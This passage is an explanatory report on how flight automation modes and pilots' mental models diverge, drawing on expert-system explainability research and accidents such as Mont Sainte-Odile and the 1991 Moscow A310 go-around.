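# Mismatches between what flight automation represents and what pilots believe, and their part in aviation accidents

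## What the flight computers hold and what pilots believe

Flight automation is the set of onboard computers that steer an airliner, set its engine thrust and follow its route on the crew's instructions. Pilots on average fly by hand for only a small part of total flight time, usually takeoff and landing, according to *Flightpath Management* (2022), a guidance document from the US Federal Aviation Administration. They supervise the automation for the rest of the flight. The computers hold a good deal of explicit knowledge, meaning rules, states, labels and values that an engineer could print out and read, unlike the learned weights of a neural network. Pilots predict what the system will do next using a mental model, a working picture of how it behaves. This model is usually accurate enough. When it is not, the aircraft may do something the crew did not expect, or the crew may take an action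 that would have been right had the automation been in a different state. Such mismatches have contributed to accidents.

### The layers of automation

The flight control computers are the closest to the control surfaces. On a fly-by-wire aircraft, they turn the movement of the pilot's stick or column into electrical commands. Many also apply envelope protection, a set of control rules that keeps the aircraft within limits such as a minimum speed or a maximum bank. They store the limits and the logic for enforcing them. *Safety behaviours* (2019), a training booklet from Australia's Civil Aviation Safety Authority (CASA), describes the stick pusher, a simpler device that does a similar job. It pushes the control column forward if the pilot does not react as the aircraft nears a stall (the loss of lift that follows when the wing meets the air at too large an angle). A pilot can fly for years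 without reaching one of these limits, and so without seeing the protection operate.

The next layer is the one pilots handle most. The autopilot moves the control surfaces, the flight director displays the same guidance for a pilot who is flying by hand, and the autothrottle (autothrust, in Airbus's vocabulary) sets engine thrust. The FAA's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014), which describes one acceptable way to get such equipment certified, treats these as a single flight guidance system. The system stores modes and targets. A mode is a setting that determines how the automation responds to inputs and what it is meant to achieve. An active mode is in control now, and an armed mode will take over when some condition is met. Targets are numbers, such as an altitude, a speed, a heading or a rate of climb.

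The flight management system sits above it and stores the performance data and the route, including waypoints, altitude and speed restrictions, and a speed profile. From these it works out a path. Under the FAA's division, the flight management system plans the path and flight guidance carries out the resulting commands. Pilots make entries for each in a different place. *Guidance Material for Mode Awareness and Energy State Management* (2023), from the Thai regulator CAAT, assigns short-term instructions, such as a temporary heading from air traffic control, to the control panel, and changes to the rest of the flight to the flight management system's keyboard and screen. The aircraft's systems can therefore store two altitudes at once, one set on the panel and another in the route. Which one governs depends on the mode and on a rule in the FAA's guidance that a climb or descent along the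 stored profile should not pass through the panel altitude, except on final approach.

Elevators and engines both affect an aircraft's speed, so the automation has to divide the work between them. CAAT explains that in a climb, the engines typically run at constant thrust and the autopilot holds the speed by raising or lowering the nose. In cruise or on approach, the autopilot holds the path and the autothrottle holds the speed. Control of the speed can therefore switch between the autopilot and the autothrottle during a flight without the pilot touching anything.

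Pilots check which modes are active and which are armed on the flight mode annunciator, a strip of short codes on the display. In most systems, active modes are green and armed modes are white or blue, according to *Flight Mode Annunciator (FMA)*, an encyclopaedia-style article. The Air Carrier Training Aviation Rulemaking Committee (ACT ARC), an industry group that advises the FAA, describes the strip as the source for "who is doing what". It also complains that manufacturers have made the crew's job harder by building in so many modes and sub-modes with complex relations among them.

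### An ordinary climb

Suppose an airliner is flying level at 10,000 feet and 250 knots, with autopilot and autothrottle engaged, and a controller clears it to 14,000 feet. The sequence below describes the modes as the FAA does, but with simplified labels. Details differ between manufacturers.

| Moment | What the machine holds | What the annunciator shows | What the pilot expects |
|---|---|---|---|
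| Level at 10,000 ft | Targets 10,000 ft and 250 kt; autopilot holds altitude, autothrottle holds speed | Altitude hold and speed, both active | No change |
| Pilot dials in 14,000 ft | New altitude target; same modes | No change (the new number appears in the panel window) | Level flight until the pilot selects a climb mode |
| Pilot presses the level-change button | Autopilot holds 250 kt with the elevators; engines at climb thrust; altitude capture armed | Level change and climb thrust active; capture armed, or nothing about capture | A climb at 250 kt that stops at 14,000 ft |
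| Approaching 14,000 ft | Capture active, with a computed curve to level flight; autothrottle back to holding speed | Capture and speed newly active, perhaps boxed or flashing | The climb eases off and the speed stays put |
| Level at 14,000 ft | Altitude hold at the new target; autothrottle holds speed | Altitude hold and speed, both active | No further change |

The pilot acted twice, once on the knob and once on the button. The autopilot then changed mode two more times and the autothrottle once. These are called indirect mode changes because the automation makes them without a direct command from the pilot. The last column leaves them out because a pilot can manage well without thinking about them. "Climb to 14,000 and stop" is a good enough model of the whole sequence. The automation has no target for the rate of climb, which is whatever the available thrust produces at 250 knots.

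This otherwise adequate model becomes risky if the pilot does something during the capture. The FAA specifically says the display should announce this brief mode, because the pilot's actions may have different effects while it lasts. For example, a button that normally selects a vertical speed may do nothing, since one acceptable design locks out most other vertical modes until the aircraft has levelled off. The guidance on capture is detailed because some earlier designs confused pilots in ways that could result in an aircraft climbing through its assigned altitude.

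Displays also differ in how much of this they show. The FAA does not ask for an indication that capture is armed if it is always armed. Garmin's *Selected Altitude Capture Mode (ALTS)*, a manual page for a smaller class of avionics, describes a white "ALTS" for the armed state. When an armed mode becomes active, according to Garmin's *Flight Director Modes*, its label moves to the active field and appears in inverse green and black for ten seconds. After that, the only sign of the change is a different word in the green field, which a pilot busy with the radio may not read.

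### Confusion, error and surprise

Writers on the subject use several overlapping terms. In this report, **mode confusion** means that the pilot believes the system is in a different mode from the one it is in, or misunderstands what the active mode does. It can last a few seconds or most of a flight. A **mode error** is an action that suits the mode the pilot assumes but is wrong in the actual one. Andre and Degani (1997) give a household example in *Do You Know What Mode You're In?* Someone watching a film presses "mute" on a universal remote when the telephone rings, but nothing happens. The last mode button pressed was "VCR", and the remote sends the television's commands only in "TV" mode.

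An **automation surprise** occurs when the automation does something its user did not expect, or fails to do something expected. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, trace how one typically develops. It starts with a wrong input or an indirect mode change. The crew then expects the automation to do something other than what it is set to do, but for a while this has no visible effect. Then the aircraft flies past the point where it should have started down, or fails to level off, and the pilots ask what it is doing and why. Woods and Sarter found that crews generally discover the problem from the aircraft's behaviour and seldom from the displays, so they may discover it too late to recover comfortably.

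A pilot who notices mode confusion may be surprised, but confusion and surprise can each occur without the other. Andre and Degani link them closely, describing automation surprise as a name people give to the results of lost mode awareness, though they also call the phrase ill-defined. If ice blocks an airspeed probe, making the readings disagree and the autopilot disconnect, a crew may be thoroughly surprised even though both pilots knew exactly which modes were active a second earlier. Conversely, suppose the pilot in the climb above believes the autopilot is holding a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute, when it is actually in level change and the aircraft happens to be climbing at about that rate. Because the aircraft levels off at 14,000 feet either way, the pilot is confused for several minutes without being surprised and has nothing to report.

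Landman (2017) distinguishes surprise, a mismatch between new information and expectations, from startle, the bodily reaction to something sudden or intense. A slow loss of speed can surprise a pilot without startling them.

Researchers disagree about how to explain these mismatches. De Boer and Dekker's *Models of Automation surprise* describes two rival accounts. One measures the individual pilot's cognition against a norm, while the other focuses on sensemaking, the continuing effort to explain events as they unfold. The idea of a faulty mental model fits the individual-cognition account better. It is still the most convenient way to compare what a pilot believes with what a computer holds, although the pilot's belief may be shifting during the comparison.

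### What pilot and machine can disagree about

A pilot can be wrong about the **rules**, meaning what a mode does. For example, a pilot who thinks the vertical-speed button always works, even during capture, would make the same mistake in a classroom.

A pilot can also be wrong about the automation's **current state**, which a classroom test would not reveal. A clear example comes from driving. One rainy night Degani set his cruise control at 40 miles per hour in slow traffic. When the road cleared, he pressed the accelerator and drove at 60 for about ten miles, and he forgot that the cruise control was engaged. He lifted his foot on the exit ramp, expecting to coast. When the speed dropped to just under 40, the cruise control took over again, and he lost control of the car as it entered the intersection. No other cars were there. Andre and Degani show that a driver who understood the system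 completely could still have made this mistake. The car had no light to indicate that the cruise control was engaged, and the switches looked the same whether the system was merely on or was engaged with the driver overriding it, so the driver had to remember which it was.

A flight computer's state includes stored values as well as modes. In November 1979 an Air New Zealand DC-10 on a sightseeing flight hit Mount Erebus in Antarctica. According to CASA, a Royal Commission attributed the accident partly to a correction of the flight-plan coordinates that nobody had mentioned to the crew. The crew expected to fly down McMurdo Sound, but the stored route led to the mountain. They could have understood perfectly how the navigation system worked and still not known that the coordinates had changed.

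Finally, pilot and machine can differ over the **meaning of a label or number**. *Flight Mode Annunciator*, an unsigned glossary of limited authority, lists "MCP SPD" (speed from the mode control panel) as both an autothrottle mode and a pitch mode. As an autothrottle mode, it would mean that the engines are holding the selected speed, and as a pitch mode, that the elevators are. A pilot can therefore read the label correctly and still be wrong about what is controlling the speed. Colour also carries meaning. "LOC" in white or blue means that the autopilot is set to pick up the radio beam aligned with the runway, and green means that it has done so.

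In practice, mistakes about the rules and mistakes about the state overlap, since a pilot who misreads a label will usually also have a wrong belief about the state. The distinction is still useful, and operational data show signs of it. ACT ARC reported that incident reports, cockpit observations and recorded flight data reveal a lack of both "understanding and awareness" of annunciated modes. Understanding concerns the rules, and awareness concerns the state.

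Many accidents in automated aircraft involve no such mismatch. The pilots of a Learjet described by CASA deliberately flew too low, told the terrain warning to shut up and disabled it moments before a crash that killed all nine people on board. They knew what the warning meant. Emirates flight 407, an Airbus A340 that left Melbourne in March 2009, is harder to classify. While calculating the takeoff speed on an electronic flight bag (a portable computer), the first officer typed a weight of 262.9 tonnes instead of 362.9. None of the four pilots caught the error, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway and struck an antenna array before it climbed away. The computer held a different number from the one the first officer had in mind, so the line between this error and a disagreement over state is not sharp. But the failure was in typing and checking, because the figure was visible, its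 meaning was clear, and the computer used it as the crew would have predicted.

### Kinds of evidence

Accident reports give the most detail about single events, but those events are rare and extreme. The reports also invite hindsight bias, which Woods and Sarter warn against. A reviewer who already knows which mode was active finds it hard to see how the crew could have missed it. Voluntary incident reports cover far more flights that ended safely, but someone has to notice a problem and choose to report it. These reports are a poor guide to how often problems occur, and CASA attaches a caution to that effect to a chart of automation problems drawn from samples of accidents, incident reports and cockpit observations.

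Surveys can estimate how often automation surprises pilots, within the limits of what pilots remember. De Boer and Hurts surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots for *Automation surprise* and estimated about three surprises per pilot per year, rarely with serious consequences. That figure would not include confusion, during a climb for example, that the pilot never noticed.

In a simulator, the experimenter always knows the true mode and can compare it with what the pilot says and does, but the flight is artificial and the pilot is being observed. Woods and Sarter describe the combined results of such studies and operational records as a funnel, with many coordination problems in the simulator, occasional ones in service that mostly come to nothing, and a small number that contribute to near misses or accidents. Formal models don't require pilots. The analyst writes out the machine's states and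 transitions and looks for places where the display, or a plausible mental model, fails to distinguish two states that behave differently. The cruise-control analysis, which is of this type, establishes that the design can mislead drivers but not how many it has misled.

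## Why knowledge written out as rules can still be hard to read

Researchers in artificial intelligence have long argued that people can check knowledge written as explicit rules more easily than knowledge spread across the weights of a neural network. *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, a 2013 post by Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, summarises the argument and quotes Galliers (1988). Galliers held that readers can examine a theory stated as logical axioms for contradictions and unintended consequences, because its symbols have precise meanings and "there can be no ambiguities of interpretation". In ordinary computer code, by contrast, Galliers held that a problem-solving system's behaviour often depends on the whole program and cannot be traced to one part. Flight automation falls somewhere between the two, because its modes,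 limits and targets are explicit but ordinary software carries them out.

The post then raises doubts about its own argument. A person may find 200 logical rules easier to follow than a probabilistic network with 200 nodes, but with 100,000 of each, the network could be easier, since a user can at least query it for the probability of a particular fact. The post also raises the question of how much of a system's transparency depends on the interface through which people inspect it. It cites Neumann (1994) on Iran Air flight 655, an airliner that US forces shot down partly because the missile system on the USS Vincennes had an unclear interface.

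The word "transparent" can describe two different properties of knowledge. Galliers's argument is about whether knowledge is **inspectable**, which means that someone with the documents and enough time can read each part and work out what it does. Pilots depend on knowledge being **interpretable in use**, which means that the person supervising the machine can tell what it is doing, why, and what it will do next, using only the displays, prior training and the time available.

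### Rules without their reasons

MYCIN, a program that Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to advise physicians on serious infections, stored its medical knowledge as if-then rules that anyone could print in English. William Clancey tried to use those rules to teach medical students. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (Clancey, 1983) describes why this was harder than he had expected.

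One rule bars the antibiotic tetracycline for patients under eight. The instruction is clear, but it omits the reason, which is that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. A physician who knows this also knows when to break the rule, such as when the infection might kill the child and stained teeth may be the lesser harm.

MYCIN could respond to "why?" only by displaying more rules. In Clancey's sample consultation, the program prompts the user to enter whether the patient is a "compromised host", meaning someone whose defences against infection are weak. Typing WHY displays the rule that uses the answer, and typing it again displays the rule that uses that rule's conclusion. The chain runs from compromised host to a suppressed immune system, then to steroid treatment, and finally to the bacteria that may be causing the patient's meningitis. It omits the fact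 that connects these steps, which is that steroids weaken the body's resistance to bacteria already living in it.

Physicians often could not explain why the rules they followed were correct, so Clancey does not attribute the gap to carelessness. The steps between evidence and conclusion stay the same from one patient to the next, so an expert does not need to rehearse them, and MYCIN performed well without them. But these steps matter in unusual cases. Clancey recalls an outbreak of Coccidioides meningitis in the San Francisco Bay Area, where the disease did not normally occur, after winds carried the organisms from the San Joaquin Valley. A physician who understood how people catch the disease could make sense of the outbreak, but MYCIN's rules could not produce the diagnosis.

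Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, found the same gap in an older program that recommended doses of digitalis, a heart drug whose useful dose is close to its poisonous one. He compares such programs to a recipe, which a cook can follow successfully without knowing what the baking powder is for. The program could translate its own code into English. If the patient's blood calcium was above 10, for example, it would report that it had set the "factor of reduction" to 0.75 and added high calcium to a list of reasons. Updating the list is bookkeeping that a physician has no use for. The report also didn't explain that the dose should come down because high calcium and digitalis both make it more likely that the wrong part of the heart will take over its rhythm.

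Swartout's remedy was to have a computer write the program from a store of medical facts and general principles of treatment, and record how it did so. When a user asked why the new program had requested the patient's potassium level, it could give the causal explanation. Reasons can therefore be stored along with rules if someone supplies them when the system is designed. However, Clancey, in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), came to regard such explanations as rationales constructed after the fact, which help a later reader see why someone wrote a rule but do not prove the rule correct. He had once labelled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows". Clancey wrote that a more accurate label would have described the rules as his group's representations of what three named doctors knew.

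Pilots can learn automation rules without learning the reasons for them. In some designs, for example, the vertical-speed button is disabled during altitude capture. Knowing this rule is enough for an ordinary climb, but a pilot who also knows what the autopilot is doing during capture can work out why the button is disabled and when it will work again.

### Categories that suit the program

A rule can also be hard to read because its categories differ from the reader's. A physician who sees a very low white cell count thinks of leukopenia, then of weakened immunity and the bacteria that take advantage of it. MYCIN had no entry for leukopenia, and its rule went straight from a white count below 2.5 to the names of three bacteria, each with a number for the strength of the evidence. The omission did not harm the program, but a student reading the rule would not find the term that linked it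 to the medicine they already knew.

Other categories changed meaning over time. For example, MYCIN's developers came to use "significance" both for evidence of infection and for cultures free of contamination. The rules kept producing correct answers, so no one had to separate the two meanings. Clancey points out that such vagueness does not harm performance but makes rules difficult to understand and change.

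Swartout observed a similar confusion in the spring of 1979, when he asked medical students and fellows to run the older digitalis program and voice any questions they had. At one point the program asked whether the patient's renal (kidney) function was stable. One user hesitated because the patient's kidneys were working abnormally but had not been getting worse. Swartout told the user that this counted as stable. The user understood the question and the patient's condition, and was unsure only how the program used the word "stable". XPLAIN did not address such questions, because that would require a model of how the user's understanding of a term differed from the program's. The trials were informal and Swartout did not formally analyze the recordings, so they show that trained people run into this problem but not how often.

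The ambiguous autopilot label "MCP SPD" presents the same difficulty, as did the navigation-database entry that helped lead an airliner off course near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. One possible remedy is to build software around categories that people already use. In MIRI's interview *Sandor Veres on autonomous agents*, Veres, a control engineer, argues that a robot is easier to understand and control if its software handles beliefs, intentions and rules of behaviour in roughly human terms. This is a designer's opinion, and he cites no test with operators. The proposal also leaves open whose terms the software should use, since even Swartout's medically trained user was unsure about the word "stable".

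### Rules that are clear one at a time

The order of conditions joined by "and" mattered in MYCIN, although it doesn't in logic, because the program worked through a rule's conditions in sequence and asked the physician for any information it lacked. The rule linking alcoholism to certain bacteria first requires the patient to be over 17. This condition kept the program from asking whether a child was an alcoholic, which the rule's writers assumed would not be the case, but someone reading the rule alone could mistake it for a medical claim about adults. MYCIN tried competing rules in the order in which people had entered them, so a student who wondered why it considered one disease before another might look for a medical reason that did not exist.

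The meaning of one rule could also depend on many others. Under one rule, if MYCIN did not know how an organism responds to oxygen, and the culture was more than two days old, there was evidence for two particular types. MYCIN tried this rule only after all the ordinary rules on the subject, so its first condition held only when none of them had reached a conclusion. A reader could understand every word of the rule and still be unable to predict when it would take effect.

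Clancey had to draw diagrams of the rule network to recover the overall plan of diagnosis. Reorganising the rules for a successor program, NEOMYCIN, took many hours of consulting the people who had written them. These readers knew the rules best, so a lack of medical knowledge does not explain the difficulty.

The same thing can happen with much simpler machinery. Suppose an autopilot has two rules: during altitude capture, it follows a curve to the selected altitude, and turning the altitude knob changes the selected altitude. Both are easy to learn, but together they don't determine what happens if the pilot turns the knob during capture. The autopilot could complete the original level-off, calculate a new curve, or abandon the capture and continue climbing. The pilot has to know which of these the designer chose.

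The number of questions like this grows quickly with the number of conditions. A list of twenty conditions that can each be true or false would fit on a page, but they have 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations. Many of these can never occur in flight, but finding out which ones requires working through the rules together. One way to do this before an aircraft enters service is model checking, in which a computer systematically searches the possible states.

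### What a mode label leaves out

A display can name the active mode correctly without showing how much the automation is correcting to maintain it, or why. *The "Problem" of Automation* (Norman, 1989) describes a China Airlines Boeing 747 whose outer right engine slowly lost power in 1985. The loss would have turned the aircraft to the right, but the autopilot compensated until it could correct no further. By then the crew had too little time to find the cause. The aircraft rolled and dived 31,500 feet before they recovered it.

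Another of Norman's cases comes from a voluntary incident report filed in 1987. An aircraft had just levelled off at 35,000 feet when the second officer noticed that the fuel level in the number 3 tank was falling, even though all three engines were drawing from number 2. The captain sent him to look at the wing from the cabin. Meanwhile the captain saw that the control wheel was turned to the right, and asked the first officer to disconnect the autopilot. The aircraft tended to roll, confirming that it was out of balance. Fuel was pouring from the wing, and the autopilot had been making up for the difference in weight.

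In both cases, the crew could in principle have noticed the wheel turning, because autopilots of this kind move the same controls that the pilots use. But a slowly turning wheel is easy to miss, and its movement doesn't show why the autopilot is correcting. Norman later took part in an informal repeat of the fuel leak in a NASA simulator. The second officer failed to notice the position of the wheel, even though he had read the report of the original incident. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that telling pilots to pay more attention is weak advice.

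Norman imagines a human first officer making the same corrections by hand. He thinks the officer would probably have remarked on having to correct more and more, and the crew would have started looking for a reason. But people do not always provide such commentary. Norman himself describes a commuter aircraft, flown without automation, that crashed on Cape Cod in 1979 after its captain became incapacitated during the approach. The first officer did not realise, because this captain rarely answered his calls anyway. Norman takes the case to show that the trouble lies in missing feedback, whether a person or a machine is controlling the aircraft.

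Designers understandably omit this feedback because the automation works without it. A device built to keep the wings level seems finished once it does so. Adding an alarm for every quantity that might drift is a poor solution, since crews already have more alarms than they can use. Norman says that a competent programmer could easily write a monitor for excessive wheel movement or a fuel leak, but the next fault would involve a different system and a slightly different anomaly. In 1989, he thought nobody yet knew how to provide such feedback for faults in general without irritating the crew.

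Any armed modes shown on the flight mode annunciator give the pilot some idea of what will happen next, but the display does not ordinarily give the reason for a mode change. A pilot who sees a new label has to work out the cause from the aircraft's altitude, speed and recent inputs.

### A person checking the machine's answers

Explanations also have to suit the job the system leaves to its user. In *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), Woods analyses a hypothetical computer consultant that asks for data and recommends a solution. The user collects the data, may request an explanation, and accepts or rejects the answer. Woods argues that this is a poor division of labour even if the computer is usually right, because the user is responsible for the outcome but takes little part in reaching it. To catch a wrong answer, the user may need much of the expertise the computer was supposed to provide,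 while getting less practice in using it.

He borrows an example from the design of integrated circuits. A program lays out a circuit but fails to connect five wires, and an engineer has to finish the job. The engineer can see everything the program did in the layout, but not why it put the other parts where it did or why it could not place the last five wires. Without that reasoning, he has to rethink the problem from the beginning.

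Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987) studied this division of labour in technicians' use of a working expert system to diagnose faults in electromechanical equipment. The system directed the work, and the technicians made the observations it called for. Cases often left the path that the system's designers had expected. Instructions could be incomplete, a technician could make a mistake that needed correcting, or the equipment could be in a condition that the system was unable to handle. Technicians then had to draw on their own knowledge of the equipment and work out what the instructions were meant to achieve. Those who took an active part in the diagnosis coped better than those who just gathered data.

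The study is closer to supervising automation than MYCIN's tutorial problems are, because participants had to get a result from a machine whose guidance no longer fit the situation. But a technician at a workbench can usually stop and think, so we cannot use the study to estimate how often pilots have such trouble or how quickly they recover from it. Flight automation also acts on the aircraft directly, whereas this expert system needed a person to carry out its instructions.

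### What written rules are good for

One advantage of explicit rules over representations that nobody can inspect is that engineers can test some of them by formal verification, proving mathematically that a system meets a precise specification. MIRI lists flight control systems, railway control and pacemakers among the applications, and notes that these methods can find rare errors that ordinary testing misses. But a proof shows only that the system meets its specification, which may leave out something important. Fox (1993), quoted in the MIRI post, warns that designers cannot foresee every condition, that users can still make errors, and that systems can still fail where they connect with others. Engineers might prove that an autopilot always changes mode at the specified altitude without having established that a pilot will expect the change.

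It is also easier to find out what went wrong in a program with written rules than in a neural network, which gives a critic much less to examine. Wallis and Shortliffe (1981) say that one purpose of a good explanation is to let people examine a program's reasoning after an error. Clancey could identify missing reasons and hidden effects of rule order in MYCIN, and then reorganise its rules, because he could read them.

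Scott, Clancey and colleagues add in *Methods for Generating Explanations* that people are more likely to accept an expert program if it can explain its actions. That may be true, but acceptance is a poor measure of understanding, because a user may find an explanation reassuring and still fail to notice when the program is wrong.

Written rules are useful for teaching too, although a student should not try to memorise all of them. MYCIN's rule on protein in the spinal fluid divides readings into five ranges and gives each range separate weights for bacterial, viral, fungal and tubercular infection. An expert reduced this to a sentence: below 40, think of a virus; above 100, think of the other three. This drops the middle range and all the weights, but a person can remember and use it. Medical students also learned that bacteria "eat" glucose, so low glucose in the spinal fluid points to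 bacterial meningitis. Biologists have since discredited the explanation, but Clancey still considers it a useful memory aid.

"Climb to 14,000 and stop" is a simplification of the same kind. A pilot who tried to rehearse every mode change behind it would have less attention for the rest of the flight. So neither the pilot nor the design is at fault just because the pilot's mental model omits much of what the computers hold. The omission is a problem only if the missing detail could become important in flight.

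### From hours to seconds

In *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems*, Moses and Shamo (2013) offer a way to make that question precise by describing the whole situation at any instant as a triple, (sₑ, sₕ, sₐ), where sₑ is the state of the environment, sₕ the information available to the human and sₐ the state of the automation. The human can distinguish two situations only if sₕ differs between them. In their example, a driver cannot tell whether brake fluid is slowly leaking as long as the low-fluid warning light is off.

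In a cockpit, then, a value or rule in sₐ cannot inform the pilot's next decision unless a display or earlier learning has made it part of sₕ, even if an engineer could read it on the ground. Even when the information is available, the pilot still has to interpret it. Moses and Shamo assume, in the designer's favor, that the display is adequate and the person reads it correctly, so their model leaves out many of the problems above.

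They accept that no operator can know everything about a complex system. They ask instead that the operator's knowledge be *sound*, meaning that it is true, and *adequate*, meaning that it is enough to recognise when the system is behaving improperly. A pilot who thinks only "climb to 14,000 and stop" knows enough to detect a failed level-off if he or she watches the altitude, but not enough to detect that the autopilot is holding the wrong speed.

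In Moses and Shamo's account, a person can also make only a limited number of inferences at a given moment. A driver who has just passed a 25 mph sign and sees 40 on the speedometer needs only one step to conclude that a speeding ticket is possible. A pilot who finds the aircraft descending unexpectedly may have to identify the active mode, recall what it controls, find the target it is using and work out what changed that target. Each step might be easy in a classroom, but on approach the pilot has to complete all of them while flying.

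People can be slow to recognise a problem even in a familiar partner. Norman cites a United Airlines simulator study in which captains pretended to become subtly incapacitated during an approach. The other pilot took between 30 seconds and four minutes to notice and correct the problem, and a quarter of the simulated aircraft hit the ground. The study did not test automation, and reluctance to take over from a captain contributed to the delay, but it gives some idea of how long a subtle failure can go uncorrected even when the evidence is visible.

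A designer who can read the rules can check them for conflicts, trace an unexpected mode change after a flight and write accurate training material. This work can help the pilot, but only if it is done before the pilot needs it. MYCIN's developers could spend hours working out what their rules did, but a pilot close to the ground needs to see the relevant consequence on the display or know it well enough to recall it at once.

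## Accident reports: autopilot modes, autothrottle modes and database entries

After a crash, investigators can usually work out what the automation was doing, because the flight recorders store what the controls and engines did and many of the modes. From the modes they can infer what the displays showed. Discovering what the pilots believed is harder, because the voice recorder preserves only what they said. Investigators often have to infer a belief that would have made the pilots' actions sensible. The pilots died in four of the five accidents below, so investigators could ask pilots what they had expected only after the fifth, at San Francisco.

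### Strasbourg: 3.3 degrees or 3,300 feet per minute

On the night of 20 January 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 from Lyon flew into a mountain while approaching Strasbourg in cloud, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The French Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) describes a rushed approach. The crew had planned a different approach from the one the controller expected, and changed their plan late. They then accepted radar guidance back to the start of the approach, but turned too tightly and came out to the left of the track. They had to correct the track, extend the flaps and landing gear, and start descending at about the same time.

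The A320's autopilot had two pairs of modes. In one, the pilot selected a heading and a vertical speed, and in the other, a track over the ground and a flight path angle. A button switched between the pairs. The same knob set the vertical speed or the angle, and the same window displayed it. According to the FAA's *Airbus A320-111*, a descent of 3,300 feet per minute appeared as "-33" and a descent angle of 3.3 degrees as "-3.3". The captain had briefed an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the aircraft descended at 3,300 feet per minute.

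The two settings are related through the aircraft's speed over the ground:

vertical speed (ft/min) = ground speed (knots) × 101.3 × tan(descent angle)

The 101.3 converts knots to feet per minute. At 170 knots, a ground speed the commission used in its calculations, an angle of 3.3 degrees gives 170 × 101.3 × 0.0577, or about 990 feet per minute. The commission's figure of about 800 feet per minute for the intended descent is based on the slower speed normal for the approach. At 170 knots, a descent of 3,300 feet per minute gives an angle of about 10.9 degrees, which is close to the roughly 11 degrees at which the aircraft hit the mountain.

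The aircraft began its descent from about 5,000 feet, 11.2 nautical miles from the Strasbourg radio beacon. It struck the ground 8.2 miles from the beacon, at 2,620 feet. A 3.3-degree descent over those three miles would have taken the aircraft down about 1,050 feet, leaving it more than 1,300 feet above the point of impact.

Neither flight recorder recorded which pair of modes was active, and the pilots did not mention it, so the Ministry of Transport and Tourism commission had to work it out from other evidence. When a pilot switches pairs during a manoeuvre, the autopilot takes the current heading or track as its new target, and the resulting correction appears as a jolt in the recorded control data. Investigators found no such jolt after the start of the last turn, so the pair had not changed. They then simulated the flight with each pair. Even at the steepest angle the pilot could select,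 9.9 degrees, the simulated aircraft reached a vertical speed of only about 3,050 feet per minute.

The way the autopilot enters a descent also gave evidence of its mode. If the actual vertical speed is far from the selected one, the autopilot lowers the nose at a fixed maximum rate and eases off only when the gap has narrowed to a certain size. That size was 1,050 feet per minute in this descent, so with 3,300 selected in vertical-speed mode, the autopilot should have eased off at 2,250, compared with about 1,965 in angle mode. The recording shows the jolt that marks this change at about 2,250. The commission concluded that the autopilot was "almost certainly" in the heading and vertical-speed pair of modes, according to the findings reproduced in the FAA's *Facts Established by the Investigation* (2022).

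Because of the same control rule, the pilots could not at first have felt how fast a descent was selected. The commission calculated that the first part of the descent would have been identical whether the pilot had selected 1,050 feet per minute or 6,000. At the higher rate, the nose just kept going down for longer.

The commission retained two explanations for why the captain selected the number, and called both "quite probable". He may have thought he was selecting an angle, because he forgot to change modes or pressed the wrong button, perhaps the similar one that switches the altitude display between feet and metres. He had good reason to be in heading mode during the turn, since the controller was giving him headings. Alternatively, he may have known that vertical speed was active and mechanically entered the "33" he remembered from the briefing, without thinking about its units. Only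 the first explanation involves mode confusion, because in the second he knew which mode was active and entered the wrong number.

The commission could not rule out a fault in the control panel either. Some months after the accident, a panel in another A320 corrupted the values that its pilots selected. The commission estimated that this fault occurred about once in a million flying hours. Reported incidents suggested that pilots confused the two modes, and took some time to notice, about once in 100,000 hours. These rough figures help explain why the commission ranked the human errors higher. In its conclusions, reproduced in the FAA's *Direct Causes of the Accident* (2022), it called a panel fault "very improbable" and said that it could not establish the reason for the descent rate with any certainty.

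Later accounts are often more confident. The Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A320-111 F-GGED, Monday 20 January 1992* states as fact that the crew did not notice the vertical-speed mode while trying to enter the angle. A research website cited in Rosenkrans's *Autoflight Audit* (2008) quotes one of the commission's hypotheses as though it were a finding. The mode-confusion explanation is plausible, and French authorities warned airlines about the risk within a month, according to the FAA's *Recommendations Concerning the Crew* (2022). But the Strasbourg accident is weaker evidence of mode confusion than its reputation suggests.

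The crew had almost a minute to see the result of the captain's turn of the knob, whatever he believed when he made it. The mode label appeared beside the number and on the primary flight display. For about the last 40 seconds, the vertical speed indicator was amber and at the end of its scale. The airspeed was also visibly rising, and the captain responded by extending the airbrakes, apparently without asking why the aircraft was accelerating. The crew did not make the height check due nine miles from the beacon, which would have shown that the aircraft was about 550 feet below the minimum, with 18 seconds left.

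Two seconds after passing that point, the captain said they would have to watch the descent. He did nothing to correct it, and from this the Ministry of Transport and Tourism commission inferred that he still did not know how fast they were descending. The co-pilot replied about the approach track, which had held most of their attention since the turn. The two had never flown together and spoke little. The captain had only 162 hours on the A320 and the co-pilot 61. The aircraft had no ground proximity warning system, which would have given them a last chance to notice the descent.

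The commission therefore treated poor monitoring and crew coordination as causes alongside the displays, which it considered adequate for normal situations but not for warning a crew of a wrong entry. Certification trials before the accident had not exposed the problem. Observers recorded 97 crew errors over 70 real and simulated flights, and analysts found none in which the cockpit's design had led a crew to misunderstand a mode, but the surviving records do not show for certain which modes the trial crews used.

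### Pushing against the autopilot: Moscow and Nagoya

An incident at Moscow in February 1991 had already shown how a pilot and an autopilot could work against each other. An Interflug Airbus A310 was coming in to land when the controller told the crew to go around because the runway was occupied. They pressed the go-around switches, and the autopilot began a climb. About 40 seconds later, the captain thought the nose was too high and pushed the control column forward, believing this would disconnect the autopilot.

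It did not. Pushing the column moves the elevators, the hinged surfaces at the back of the tailplane. The autopilot was still commanding a climb, and it tilted the whole tailplane (the horizontal stabiliser) the other way. The autopilot eventually disconnected, but the pilots did not notice, and the stabiliser stayed where it was. The aircraft climbed almost vertically, stalled, dived and climbed again. It stalled four times in just over six minutes before the crew regained control and landed with all 109 people unhurt. Johann Reuss, who led the German investigation, attributed the incident to disrupted communication between the machine and its pilots.

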